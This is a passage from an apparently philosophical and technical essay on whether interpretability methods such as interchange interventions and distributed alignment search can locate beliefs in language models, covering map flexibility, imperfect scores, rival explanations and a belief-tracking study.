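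They prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions. The result covers every intervention that copies values from other runs, including runs that already contain such interventions. The conditions are:

1. Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, even though there are infinitely many.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer, so the network never completely loses information about its input.
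3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very demanding for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialized transformer almost surely meets the second if it computes with unlimited precision. The third can fail if a model has tokens it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

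The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. In a simplified version for one layer and the key-and-box stories, each story has a serial number, and the map re-describes the network's state so that every coordinate holds that number. Story 7 becomes (7, 7, 7). The first coordinate is labeled the belief, the second the desire, and the third is a spare. The agent's belief can be read from the first coordinate, but only because the number there identifies the entire story.

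Suppose the agent in story 7 believes the key is on the left and wants the key, while the agent in story 12 believes the key is on the right and wants the coin. Copying the belief from story 12 into story 7 gives (12, 7, 7). No story produces this combination, so the map may translate it back into any unused network state. The folk model predicts the agent will open the right box and say the key is on the right, so the map's builder picks a state from which the network gives those answers, such as one very close to its state in a story where the agent sees the key on the right and wants it.

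A small enough change to a state doesn't change the answer, so uncountably many states lead to each answer. Only countably many combinations need a state, so there are always enough states. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and the resulting map has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

The network deserves little of the credit for this score. The builder of the map used the folk model to find out what the answers should be, then chose states that produce them. The same procedure works for theories that contradict folk psychology. Imagine a "backward theory" in which an agent first settles on a box, C, and later works out what to say about the key from that choice and its desire:

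- C = (where the agent saw or heard that the key is) XOR E
- D = E
- A = C
- R = C XOR D

An agent of this kind behaves just like the one in the key-and-box model, but the two theories differ on what interventions do. In the folk theory, changing what the agent wants changes which box it opens but not its answer about the key, while in the backward theory it changes the answer but not the box. If a network meets the five conditions and handles the stories correctly, both theories get a perfect score under unrestricted maps.

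### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues also got high scores from networks that don't. Their complicated maps were small reversible neural networks, which can be run backward exactly. They trained these maps on interchange interventions, as in DAS, and scored them on interventions not used in training.

They started with judging whether two pairs of objects agree. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. When they allowed only rotations, the variables for whether each pair matches became much harder to find in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A conclusion about *where* a network computes something can therefore depend on the maps the experimenter allows. On a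 randomly initialized copy of the network, the most complicated map still had an IIA of over 80%.

They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models, and the task of naming the person who receives something, as in the earlier example about Mary and John. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which represents whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learn the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with them too. They also got an IIA of 100% with randomly initialized models of every size.

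These scores are possible because every scored run includes an intervention. The map helps set the state from which the network produces its answer, so the map can learn the task in place of the network.

The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to get the task right only at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map scored almost 100% before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The small network showed a similar pattern. Training seems to arrange the relevant information so that simpler maps can extract it. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the highest score.

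The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from a limited number of examples. In the pairs task, the hypothesis that the network stores the first object scored only about 50% whichever map the researchers used. The network's state probably contained the information, since the researchers found no two inputs with the same state among 1.28 million. A reversible map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million couldn't get above 55% on its training set. So a bad hypothesis can still fail with a flexible map, though perhaps only because the map is too small to memorize the answers. Geiger and colleagues say the researchers found the maps strikingly difficult to learn, which fits this result better than it fits the perfect scores on random language models.

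### What a rotation can't do

The usual way to avoid the problem is to allow only linear maps. The two-neuron site from the discussion of DAS shows what this restriction achieves. After the experimenter undoes the 45-degree rotation, each story is one corner of a square, with B on one axis and D on the other. The folk theory passes with this map. The backward theory passes too if the experimenter adds one non-linear step:

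*If D is above ½, replace B with 1 − B. Otherwise leave B alone.*

The first coordinate now holds C, the choice of box, and applying the step again restores the original state. An agent that believes the key is on the left and wants it starts at (0, 0). If we change its desire to 1 while keeping C at 0, translating back gives B = 1 and D = 1. The agent still opens the left box but now says the key is on the right, as the backward theory predicts.

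No rotation can reproduce the changes the backward theory requires. Under that theory, changing the desire has to move the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in one story and from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in another. These moves follow different diagonals of the square, but copying along a single direction moves the state only along that direction. A larger site might have a separate direction for the choice of box, but if the spoken answer depends only on B, copying along that direction would leave the answer unchanged, when under the backward theory it should change.

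This gives a reason from folk psychology itself to prefer linear maps. The belief that the key is on the left is supposed to be the same state whether the agent wants the key or the coin, so changing it should involve the same kind of change in both cases. The extra step breaks this rule because "C = 0" now means "believes left and wants the key, or believes right and wants the coin", which is a disjunction much like "r₁ or r₃".

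Linear maps are also a sensible guide to what a network uses, because later parts of the network can easily read information that an earlier part holds in linear form. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear realization in a pretrained large language model.

Non-linear codes do exist elsewhere. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The researchers called these "onion" representations. Symbols in different positions can share a direction, so no rotation gives each position its own subspace. Some other shapes are less of a problem. Language models seem to place the days of the week around a circle, and a linear map can copy a circle as long as the experimenter gives the variable at least two dimensions.

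Folk psychology doesn't require beliefs to be encoded linearly. A network with a nonlinear code for its beliefs, such as an onion-like one, could have states that occupy all the folk roles and still fail every linear test, so such a failure is weak evidence that no states occupy those roles. A linear map can also be too flexible. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes had a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that the rotations too had partly learned the task.

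### Charging for complexity

An experimenter could allow every map but require more evidence for the complicated ones. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can memorize the answers it is supposed to find. Some subtracted the probe's score on arbitrary labels from its score on the real ones, some plotted accuracy against complexity, and others counted the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that these methods did not settle the debate. They call the corresponding problem for causal abstraction the non-linear representation dilemma, meaning that without assuming linearity, there is no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

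Penalizing complex mappings works well against lookup tables, which may need an entry for every pairing of a base story with a different source story. There are 9,900 such pairings with 100 stories and 999,000 with 1,000 stories. A direction in activation space takes the same number of parameters to specify however many stories there are.

But the complexity penalty does little against the non-linear step above, which takes two short sentences to describe. Only the backward theory needs this step, so applying the penalty strictly would favor the folk theory by a small margin. That margin is an uncomfortable basis for a claim about a machine's beliefs, especially since we could have chosen C and D as our starting coordinates, and then the folk theory would have needed the extra step.

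Untrained networks provide a rough limit on how complex a map can be, without requiring a theory of simplicity. If a type of map scores as well on an untrained copy of a network as on the trained one, its score isn't evidence of what the network learned. By this standard, rotations were informative about the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but eight-layer maps were not, at least when the test sentences used familiar names.

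### Natural states and single neurons

The rock, the bucket and the backward theory seem wrong because they group together states that have only the label in common. In the 1980s Lewis came to think that some properties are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates. This answers Newman directly, because most of the 512 relations among three objects aren't natural. Chalmers considered requiring naturalness for computation but left the matter open, and Schiller offers the swapping constraint as a way to make that requirement precise.

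Someone still has to say which of a network's states are natural, and individual neurons are an obvious candidate. If each neuron represented one concept, an experimenter could ban rotations and search only for groups of neurons, as a mask does. Many researchers reject this restriction because neurons often mix unrelated concepts. In the pairs task, maps that left the neurons unchanged generally had the lowest scores.

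Some evidence still suggests that neurons are special. Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information, and later researchers found outlier activations that align with individual neurons. Sutter and colleagues describe most of this evidence as indirect.

This evidence is a reason to try a mask over neurons before a rotation. If a small group of neurons passes the test for belief, the result is much stronger than a similar score from a rotation, because the experimenter had much less freedom to fit the data.

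It is a much weaker reason to rule out rotations. Even if every neuron has one job, a job may involve many neurons, and two attitudes could use some of the same ones. The vectors in the residual stream, where it is safest to look for a belief, combine the outputs of many neurons, and their coordinates needn't be as easy to interpret as individual neurons. A neuron that is easy to describe doesn't necessarily have the effects its description suggests. In the benchmark results described earlier, neither neuron masks nor DAS did better on every task.

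### Looking for content first

Some philosophers would restrict the maps by asking what a system's states represent before asking what it computes. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model describes it accurately, meaning that the system reliably moves between the model's states according to the model's instructions. If the model's states include "believes that the key is on the left", the model arguably describes accurately only systems that have a state with that content.

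Anyone testing analytic functionalism would argue in a circle if they started by assuming which state is the belief, since the causal role is supposed to determine that. They could instead use weaker conditions, such as the three that Geiger and colleagues take from Harding: a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can be wrong.

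The condition about information is very easy to meet, because a network that meets the theorem's second condition carries information about everything in the story at every layer. The condition about use is more helpful because it excludes the untrained networks, which don't perform the task at all. But it can't distinguish the folk theory from the backward theory. Under the non-linear map, C carries information about the choice of box, affects what the agent does and can take the wrong value, so it meets the three conditions as well as B does.

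### Success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion, in the same minimal sense of "implement" that they apply to the second circuit for the pairs task. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

They think that even a strange map would be enough if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of responses by one system at one time. But we usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on a task that nobody has fully defined. Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the first test didn't identify what she had learned. We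 can't use a lookup table to predict how she will do with arrows, because it has no entries for them.

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 410-million-parameter model, with no names in common between the training and test sentences. On the untrained model, even complicated maps now failed. On the trained model, a reversible map still scored 100%, and a rotation scored reasonably well. So the earlier perfect score on the untrained model seems to have depended on the same names appearing in both training and test sentences.

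Geiger and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found evidence that the right map can also predict behavior. In one example, a model judges whether a price lies between two amounts, and the experimenter changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira, which shouldn't affect the comparison. Knowing where the model stores the causally important variables helped predict how well it would do on such variations, including some where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model was right when it had correctly matched the new input to an algorithm it already used.

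The same idea gives a further test for a belief direction. The experimenter keeps the direction fixed, writes stories with unfamiliar objects or puzzling sentences, and runs the network on them without intervening. The network's state along the direction indicates what the agent supposedly believes in each story. If the network relies on the direction, this reading should predict where the agent will say the key is, including in stories the network gets wrong. A direction that works only through a dormant pathway would be unlikely to pass, since an ordinary run doesn't activate that pathway.

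Testing on new names and objects won't expose every bad map. The non-linear step that makes the backward theory fit operates on B and D, whatever the objects are called, so it works as well for umbrellas as for keys. The reversible map scored perfectly on new names, but it may still be doing some of the computing itself. An experimenter also needs to test each map on new *kinds* of situation.

For example, the story could leave out the errand. The agent sees the key, nobody asks it to unlock a door or feed a meter, and somebody asks where the key is. The folk theory predicts the answer from the belief alone. The backward theory has no choice of box to work from, so it needs an extra rule for this case. If the network answers correctly, and the frozen belief direction controls its answer just as it did in the stories with errands, the folk theory covers the new case without change. That would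 be a much better reason to prefer the folk theory than its slightly shorter description.

The minimal sense of "implement" is too weak for Lewis's identity argument. If a network needed only to meet the theorem's conditions and behave correctly in the stories, its behavior would guarantee that it had states in the roles of B and D. The intervention would be pointless, and functionalism would become a theory about behavior, as Godfrey-Smith warned. The network would also have states in the roles of the backward theory and of every other theory that fits its behavior.

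An experimenter should therefore claim to have found a belief only after specifying the type of map and checking that it fails where it should. Before looking at the results for the folk theory, the experimenter can choose the type of map, then run the full search on an untrained copy of the network and again on the trained network with the backward theory as the target. If either search succeeds on new stories, that type of map is too flexible to support the claim. A linear map is the sensible place to start, and an experimenter who needs a more complicated one should show that it makes the same change to a belief whatever the agent wants.

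## Imperfect scores and rival occupants

Suppose a belief direction passes all these checks and has an IIA of 78% on new stories. On Lewis's account, "belief" can still name this state if it comes close enough to realizing the folk theory, and closer than anything else in the network. Lewis didn't supply a measure of closeness. IIA could serve as one, but very different states can have the same score.

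### What a score of 78% leaves open

In a hypothetical set of stories, the agent always hears a report of where the key is and sometimes also sees the key. When the agent sees the key, the report is random, so it is right half the time. The site under test holds only what the agent heard. Every swap gives the predicted result if neither the base agent nor the source agent sees the key, because both believe what they heard. If either of them sees it, a swap gives the predicted result only half the time, by chance.

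| Share of stories in which the agent sees the key | IIA of the hearsay record when tested as the belief |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

The network is the same in every row, so IIA measures nearness only relative to the pairs the experimenter chose. Results also depend on the choice of intervention. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) merged the internal units of a network that recognizes handwritten digits and compared the smaller network with the original after matching swaps. The two networks gave the same answer 98% of the time when each swap replaced about a tenth of the merged units, but only 56% of the time when each swap replaced about half.

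IIA also counts every pair equally, although some platitudes matter more than others. The hearsay record scores 78%, but it completely violates the platitude that people believe what they see, because it does no better than an inert site on pairs in which somebody sees the key. Another site might score 78% with failures scattered over every kind of story. Those failures are much less serious, because the platitudes only describe what people tend to do. An experimenter should therefore report a separate score for the pairs that test each platitude. A chance-level score on any strict platitude rules the site out, whatever its average.

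The definition of IIA sets no pass mark. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analysis with a 70% success rate is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The answer depends on where the failures occur.

### Sorting the inputs into buckets

*Bucketing the Good Apples* treats each input that the network answers correctly as a point in a graph. Two points are connected if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A set of points that are all connected to each other is called a clique, and the high-level model fits the network perfectly on the inputs in that set.

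*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already used such graphs, with 1,000 examples each, to look for the largest clique. One failed swap can keep an input out of a clique, so the newer method accepts a group if at least 98% of the possible lines are present. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the method starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group densest. It sets aside the largest group it finds, called a bucket, and can then repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

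The last step is to train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using features that people have labeled or features from inside the network. If it succeeds, the boundary between the buckets isn't just an accident of the sample.

The clearest example is a small GPT-2 model trained to compute a logical formula:

o₅ = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃

Each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ is true half the time, and the model is 99.7% accurate. A DAS search for the output, o₅, found a site in layer 7, well before the end of the input, with an IIA of about 78%. The site's largest bucket mostly contained inputs where (o₁ AND o₂) is false. On those inputs the output equals o₃, so a site that tracks only o₃ looks as if it tracks the output.

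We can calculate such a site's expected score. After a swap, the network combines the source's o₃ with the base's (o₁ AND o₂), while the hypothesis predicts the source's output.

| Source's o₃ | (o₁ AND o₂) in base and source | Share of pairs | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Same or different | 8/16 | Yes |
| False | Same | 5/16 | Yes |
| False | Different | 3/16 | No |

The expected score is 13/16, or 81%, close to the 78% that the search found. An inert site would get 53% on the same pairs.

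The remaining inputs, for which (o₁ AND o₂) is true, also formed a bucket with a high IIA. But the output is always true for those inputs, so any site would score high on them. An experimenter should compare each bucket's score with the score an inert site would get on the same inputs.

The buckets also suggested a better hypothesis, in which (o₁ AND o₂) is a separate variable. DAS found an almost perfect match for that variable at a later word position and a weaker match earlier on. Sorting the inputs for the site of the weaker match into buckets separated out o₁. The researchers recovered the whole formula this way, starting from only the output.

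The hearsay record would show up in the same way. Stories in which the agent sees nothing would form one large bucket. Stories in which the agent sees the key on the left would form another, but it would be empty because swaps between them shouldn't change anything. A classifier given only whether the agent saw the key could tell the large bucket from the rest. The experimenter should then look for separate records of what the agent saw and what it heard, and for a later site where the network combines them. In the logic task, the complete output had an almost perfect match at the final position, so a score of 78% may only mean that the experimenter looked too early.

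### States that work in some contexts

The same method gives less tidy results in pretrained models. In one task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Whole-state patching in layer 15 gave a graph with only 24% of the possible lines. The good bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other bucket consisted mostly of questions about the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found this pattern earlier by checking each position separately.

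A classifier given only the statement's place picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, while one given features from inside the model picked out inputs with an IIA of 98%. The model's internal state therefore predicts where the hypothesis holds better than the label the researchers chose.

The key-and-box example could have the same problem. With two boxes, every location is either first or last in the list, and a record of position works well in both places. A state could therefore pass as the belief in every two-box story but fail with six boxes.

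In the other task, the researchers tried to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. A subspace trained with MDAS, the variant of DAS built for this purpose, had an IIA of 14.3% on new cities. Bucketing found two groups of cities with an IIA of about 98%, one English-speaking and one Spanish-speaking. The researchers conclude that the subspace preserves a few coarse language clusters. This may overstate the result, because copying the language of one English-speaking city into another should leave the output unchanged, and so would intervening on a subspace that has no effect.

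When a state works in only some contexts, whether it is a near-realization of belief depends on what those contexts have in common. A belief is supposed to guide action whatever its source and whatever the agent wants. A state that works only after hearsay, or only when the agent wants the key, has a narrower role than a belief does. A state that fails only in long or confusing stories is a more plausible near-realization, since people also lose track of things. Reporting 98% on stories with up to three boxes and chance on longer ones is more informative than reporting an average of 78%. The experimenter has to test the restriction on new stories, because discarding the swaps that failed would raise the score on the original ones.

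### Combining incomplete theories

Pîslar and colleagues assign different inputs to different high-level models. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and used DAS to look for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. The separate numbers fitted well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the total did. In the layers between, the separate numbers and the partial sums all fitted imperfectly, so the network seems to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

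The total fitted perfectly in every layer, even before the network had added anything. With 256 dimensions, DAS could find a subspace that carried everything relevant to the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps. The equivalent for the key and the box would be a single variable that stores both of the agent's responses.

A combined model assigns some inputs to one hypothesis, some to another and the remainder to the trivial model. Its *strength* is the share of inputs it assigns to the hypotheses, and its faithfulness is its IIA. Raising one usually lowers the other. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single hypotheses could cover at most about half of the inputs with a perfect IIA, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. But when the researchers required an IIA of only 80%, every hypothesis, combined or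 not, covered all the inputs, so that threshold would have accepted them all.

A combined folk theory might put the belief at one site in stories with seeing and at another in stories with hearsay. This can be legitimate, since Lewis allowed that one occupant could be the state of whichever register a switch selects. But the switch has to be part of the network, not just the experimenter's way of sorting the stories. The experimenter should look for a state that controls which site the network uses, change it, and check that the other site takes over. Without that evidence, dividing up the stories gives the experimenter much the same freedom as a gerrymandered map.

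### How certain the score is

A score from a sample of swaps also has a margin of error. Suppose an experimenter decides in advance to run n independent swaps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that with probability 1 − δ the true IIA is no further from the measured one than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 swaps, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points. A measured score of 78% would mean a true score between about 74% and 82%, a range that includes the 81% expected of a site that tracks only o₃.

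The guarantee fails if the experimenter checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good. Asiaee recommends *anytime-valid* bounds, which hold at every sample size, so the experimenter can check the score at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²). This widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points. More sophisticated bounds are narrower when the results vary little. In one test with a true score of about 99%, they needed 64 samples to establish that it was above 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141.

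Three further features are useful here:

- To compare two candidate sites, the experimenter can run both on the same pairs and put a bound on the difference. This usually needs fewer swaps than bounding each score separately.
- To look for failures, the experimenter can test suspicious stories more often and give each one less weight. If locked boxes appear in 1% of stories but 20% of the tests, each of those tests counts for a twentieth of its usual weight, and the score still describes the original mix.
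- To choose the best of 300 sites, the experimenter can divide δ by 300. Otherwise the winner's margin of error is too small.

The bounds assume that the tests are independent. A hundred stories give 9,900 ordered pairs, but tests on these pairs aren't independent, because each story appears in many pairs.

Asiaee states clearly that the method certifies the estimate, not the interpretation. In the hearsay example, a million swaps would establish very precisely that the record of what the agent heard scores 78%.

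### How many explanations fit one small network

Even a perfect score wouldn't settle which state "belief" names, because another state might have a perfect score too. Lewis held that the detective's names would name nobody if two trios fitted the story, even if the trios overlapped. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fitted it, and so did Green, Peacock and Scarlet, "Y" would name nobody, even though Peacock is in both trios. By the same reasoning, if a network had two equally good candidates for belief and only one for desire, neither word would name anything in it. The same applies if two near-realizations come equally close to fitting.

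Such ties are very common in small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed as many explanations as they could. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits (parts of the network that compute XOR on their own) and then for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also worked from algorithms, taking two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%.

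| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of consistent interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Perfect mappings from the network to the two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect mappings, so some of the tied mappings were to different algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

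These networks had a very simple task. XOR has two binary inputs, so apart from random noise there are only four cases and 16 ordered pairs of cases, and many mappings can satisfy so few tests. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The second response and second source of information in the key-and-box model should help for the same reason.

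Those explanations don't each amount to a separate occupant, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on continuing a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C, with the right word. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rarer words for others. The circuits looked specialized, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Copying internal states between common-word and rare-word inputs also worked. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". Their tests could detect a real difference, as they did in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

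An experimenter who finds one belief direction in stories about keys and another in stories about umbrellas should run the same kind of check. If the direction found in the key stories also works in umbrella stories, and so does a state copied from a key story, the two searches have probably found the same occupant.

### One occupant or several

If two sites still look like rivals, they may form a *relay*, in which the earlier site passes the belief to the later one. They may instead be *parallel copies*, neither of which feeds the other, or they may belong to *rival theories* that fit the network equally well.

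In a relay, both sites can score 100%, because overwriting the early one also changes the later one. Parallel copies can't both score 100% if nothing else in the network carries the key's location. In a story with the key on the left, copying "right" into site 1 should make the agent answer "right" if site 1 is enough to determine the belief. In a story with the key on the right, copying "left" into site 2 should make the agent answer "left" if site 2 is enough. But in both cases site 1 holds "right" and site 2 holds "left", so the network has to give the same answer, and at least one of the sites must fail on some pairs.

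The table compares a relay from site 1 to site 2 with the earlier network, which stores the location twice and acts on "right" whenever either copy holds that value.

| Key's location in the base story | Intervention | Relay | Parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Copy "right" into site 1 | Right | Right |
| Left | Copy "right" into site 1 and hold site 2 at its base value | Left | Right |
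| Left | Copy "right" into site 2 | Right | Right |
| Right | Copy "left" into site 1 | Left | Right |
| Right | Copy "left" into site 2 | Left | Right |
| Right | Copy "left" into both | Left | Left |

Each parallel copy scores 75% alone, with every failure in the same direction, and the two together score 100%. On Lewis's account the copies do not tie, because together they come nearer to realizing the theory than either does alone. Parallel copies can therefore also produce a score in the high 70s, which can be corrected by widening the intervention site to include both.

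Parts of a single site in a pretrained model can look like many sufficient sites. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz then copied in the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is, and the models usually switched to "Simba". Where all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

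But the neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate sufficient groups were most common when the right answer had only a small lead. Half of a distributed state may be enough to change the answer there. Yavuz tested only the switch from the full answer to the intermediate one, so the groups might not suffice in the other direction. Copying values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was mere disruption. Measuring log odds and running the swaps in both directions would help to distinguish two separate occupants of a role from two parts of a single occupant.

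A relay, in which successive layers pass along the same content, shouldn't count as double occupancy either. If it did, the roles of human beliefs would have multiple occupants too, since signals in the brain pass through many neurons between the eye and the hand. Folk psychology has no platitudes about what happens to a belief from one moment of processing to the next, so it gives no reason to treat the stages as rivals. The natural occupant is the content that the network carries from layer to layer.

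To decide between rival theories, the experimenter needs an intervention for which they predict different results. The formulas (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ and (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃) always give the same output, but they compute different intermediate values. Finding a site for (o₁ AND o₂) supports the first formula. Ruling out the second also requires a search for (o₁ OR o₃), because both kinds of search often succeed in small networks. If the experimenter finds sites for both, they can give the sites conflicting values and see which one the output follows.

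Lorenz and Tull define *interchange abstraction*, a weaker relation than constructive abstraction. It requires a theory to match the network only on states that inputs produce, including combinations of states from different inputs. Interchange interventions therefore can't break a tie between theories that differ only about other states. Some theories, such as the folk models with and without an intention, aren't really rivals, because both can be true of the same network.

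### Whether a tie matters

Suppose two candidates for belief survive all of this. Méloux and colleagues note that for some purposes it doesn't matter which one we choose. If both explanations predict what the network will do and allow us to control it, a practical user may not care which is right. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

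A claim about what the network believes needs a theory of reference that can tolerate ties. Lewis discussed a rule from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that does:

∃x T[x] → T[t]

Under this rule, if anything realizes the theory, the theoretical terms name the members of *some* realization. If there are two realizations, the terms still name something, but the rule doesn't determine which realization they pick out. Lewis rejected the rule in 1972 because he wanted terms with more than one realization to name nothing. He later held that such terms are ambiguous, a view almost as tolerant of multiple realizations as the rule he had rejected. Multiple realizations are even less of a problem for role functionalists, who require only that a network have at least one state that plays the role.

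On the tolerant views, a tie is a problem only when the candidates disagree. If both hold "left" in an ordinary run, the network believes that the key is on the left, whichever of them is the belief. If one holds "left" and the other "right", there may be no fact about what it believes. The experimenter can measure how often the candidates disagree by reading both in new stories without intervening. If they agree in 99% of runs, the tie hardly affects what we can say about the network's beliefs, although it remains unsettled which state is the belief.

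Tolerating ties makes it more important to restrict the alignment maps. Lewis required a unique realization, which would rule out the claim that a network has beliefs when thousands of arbitrary mappings fit it equally well. Without that requirement, only the restrictions on the maps rule out such a claim.

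## Tests on belief tracking and related tasks in language models

No published experiment seems to have run all of these checks on a language model using a theory of belief and desire. The closest is *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, in which Prakash and colleagues worked out how three language models answer questions about what the characters in a story believe. They proposed a causal model and a location in the network for each of its variables, then tested the proposal with interchange interventions. The evidence is good, but it supports a theory of how the networks track characters' beliefs, not a theory of the networks' own beliefs.

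### Stories about bottles and cups

In a typical story from the CausalToM dataset, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The right answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when the same question is about Bob. Some stories also specify whether one character can observe the other. The stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and an experimenter can change any of these without making the story incoherent.

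Prakash and colleagues tried fifteen models, and only three were right more than 80% of the time both with and without the sentences about who can observe whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

Two features of the CausalToM stories limit what they can show about folk psychology. First, the prompt states that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, so the models may just be following instructions. Second, the stories contain no false beliefs, because nobody changes a container's contents after filling it, and each character is therefore either right about a container or has no belief about it.

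The hypothesis is that the network uses *ordering labels*, which mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind:

1. At the word for each drink, the network stores copies of the labels of the character and container that go with it. These copies are the *address*. Next to them is the drink's own label, the *payload*.
2. When the question arrives, the network copies the labels of the character and container it asks about to the end of the prompt. These copies are the *pointer*.
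3. Attention finds the drink whose address matches the pointer, and brings back that drink's label.
4. The drink's label now serves as a pointer itself. Attention goes back to the drink with that label and fetches the word, such as "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

### An answer from neither run

The most informative experiment copies the state at the last word of the prompt. The base story is the one above. In the source story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with something else. Both prompts include the same question about Carla's cup.

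| What the copied state carries | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | Coffee |
| The finished answer | Tea |
| The label "first" | Beer |

In Llama-3-70B, copying the state at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", although neither original run has that answer. After layer 56, the copy produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. So the last position first holds a reference to the right drink, and holds the drink itself only a few layers later.

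This result does well on several of the earlier checks. Every predicted answer differs from the base answer, so an inert site would score zero. The site is in the residual stream, and copying the whole state works as well as copying a subspace found with a learned mask. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a learned direction activating an otherwise unused pathway. Eighty successes out of 80 put the true rate above about 95%, provided the pairs are independent and the layer wasn't chosen for its score.

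The result has two weaknesses. With only two drinks in the story, a disturbance that made the network name the other drink would also produce "beer". Prakash and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the experiments in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, containers and drinks, and they found the same mechanism. The other weakness is that Carla, the cup and the tea all come first in the source story. A state carrying the labels of the character and container would therefore lead to "beer" just as one carrying the drink's label would. Separating these labels takes further experiments at other sites:

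| What the network holds | Where | Layers in Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the characters and containers | At their own words in the story | 20–34 |
| Addresses and payloads | At the words for the drinks | 33–38 |
| Label of the right drink | At the last word of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | At the last word of the prompt | After 56 |

One of these experiments tests two predictions that few other theories would share. Swapping the labels at the names and containers changes both the addresses and the pointer, so they still match and the answer should stay the same. If the experimenter also freezes the states at the drink words, only the pointer changes, and the answer should switch to the other drink. The network behaved as predicted in both cases.

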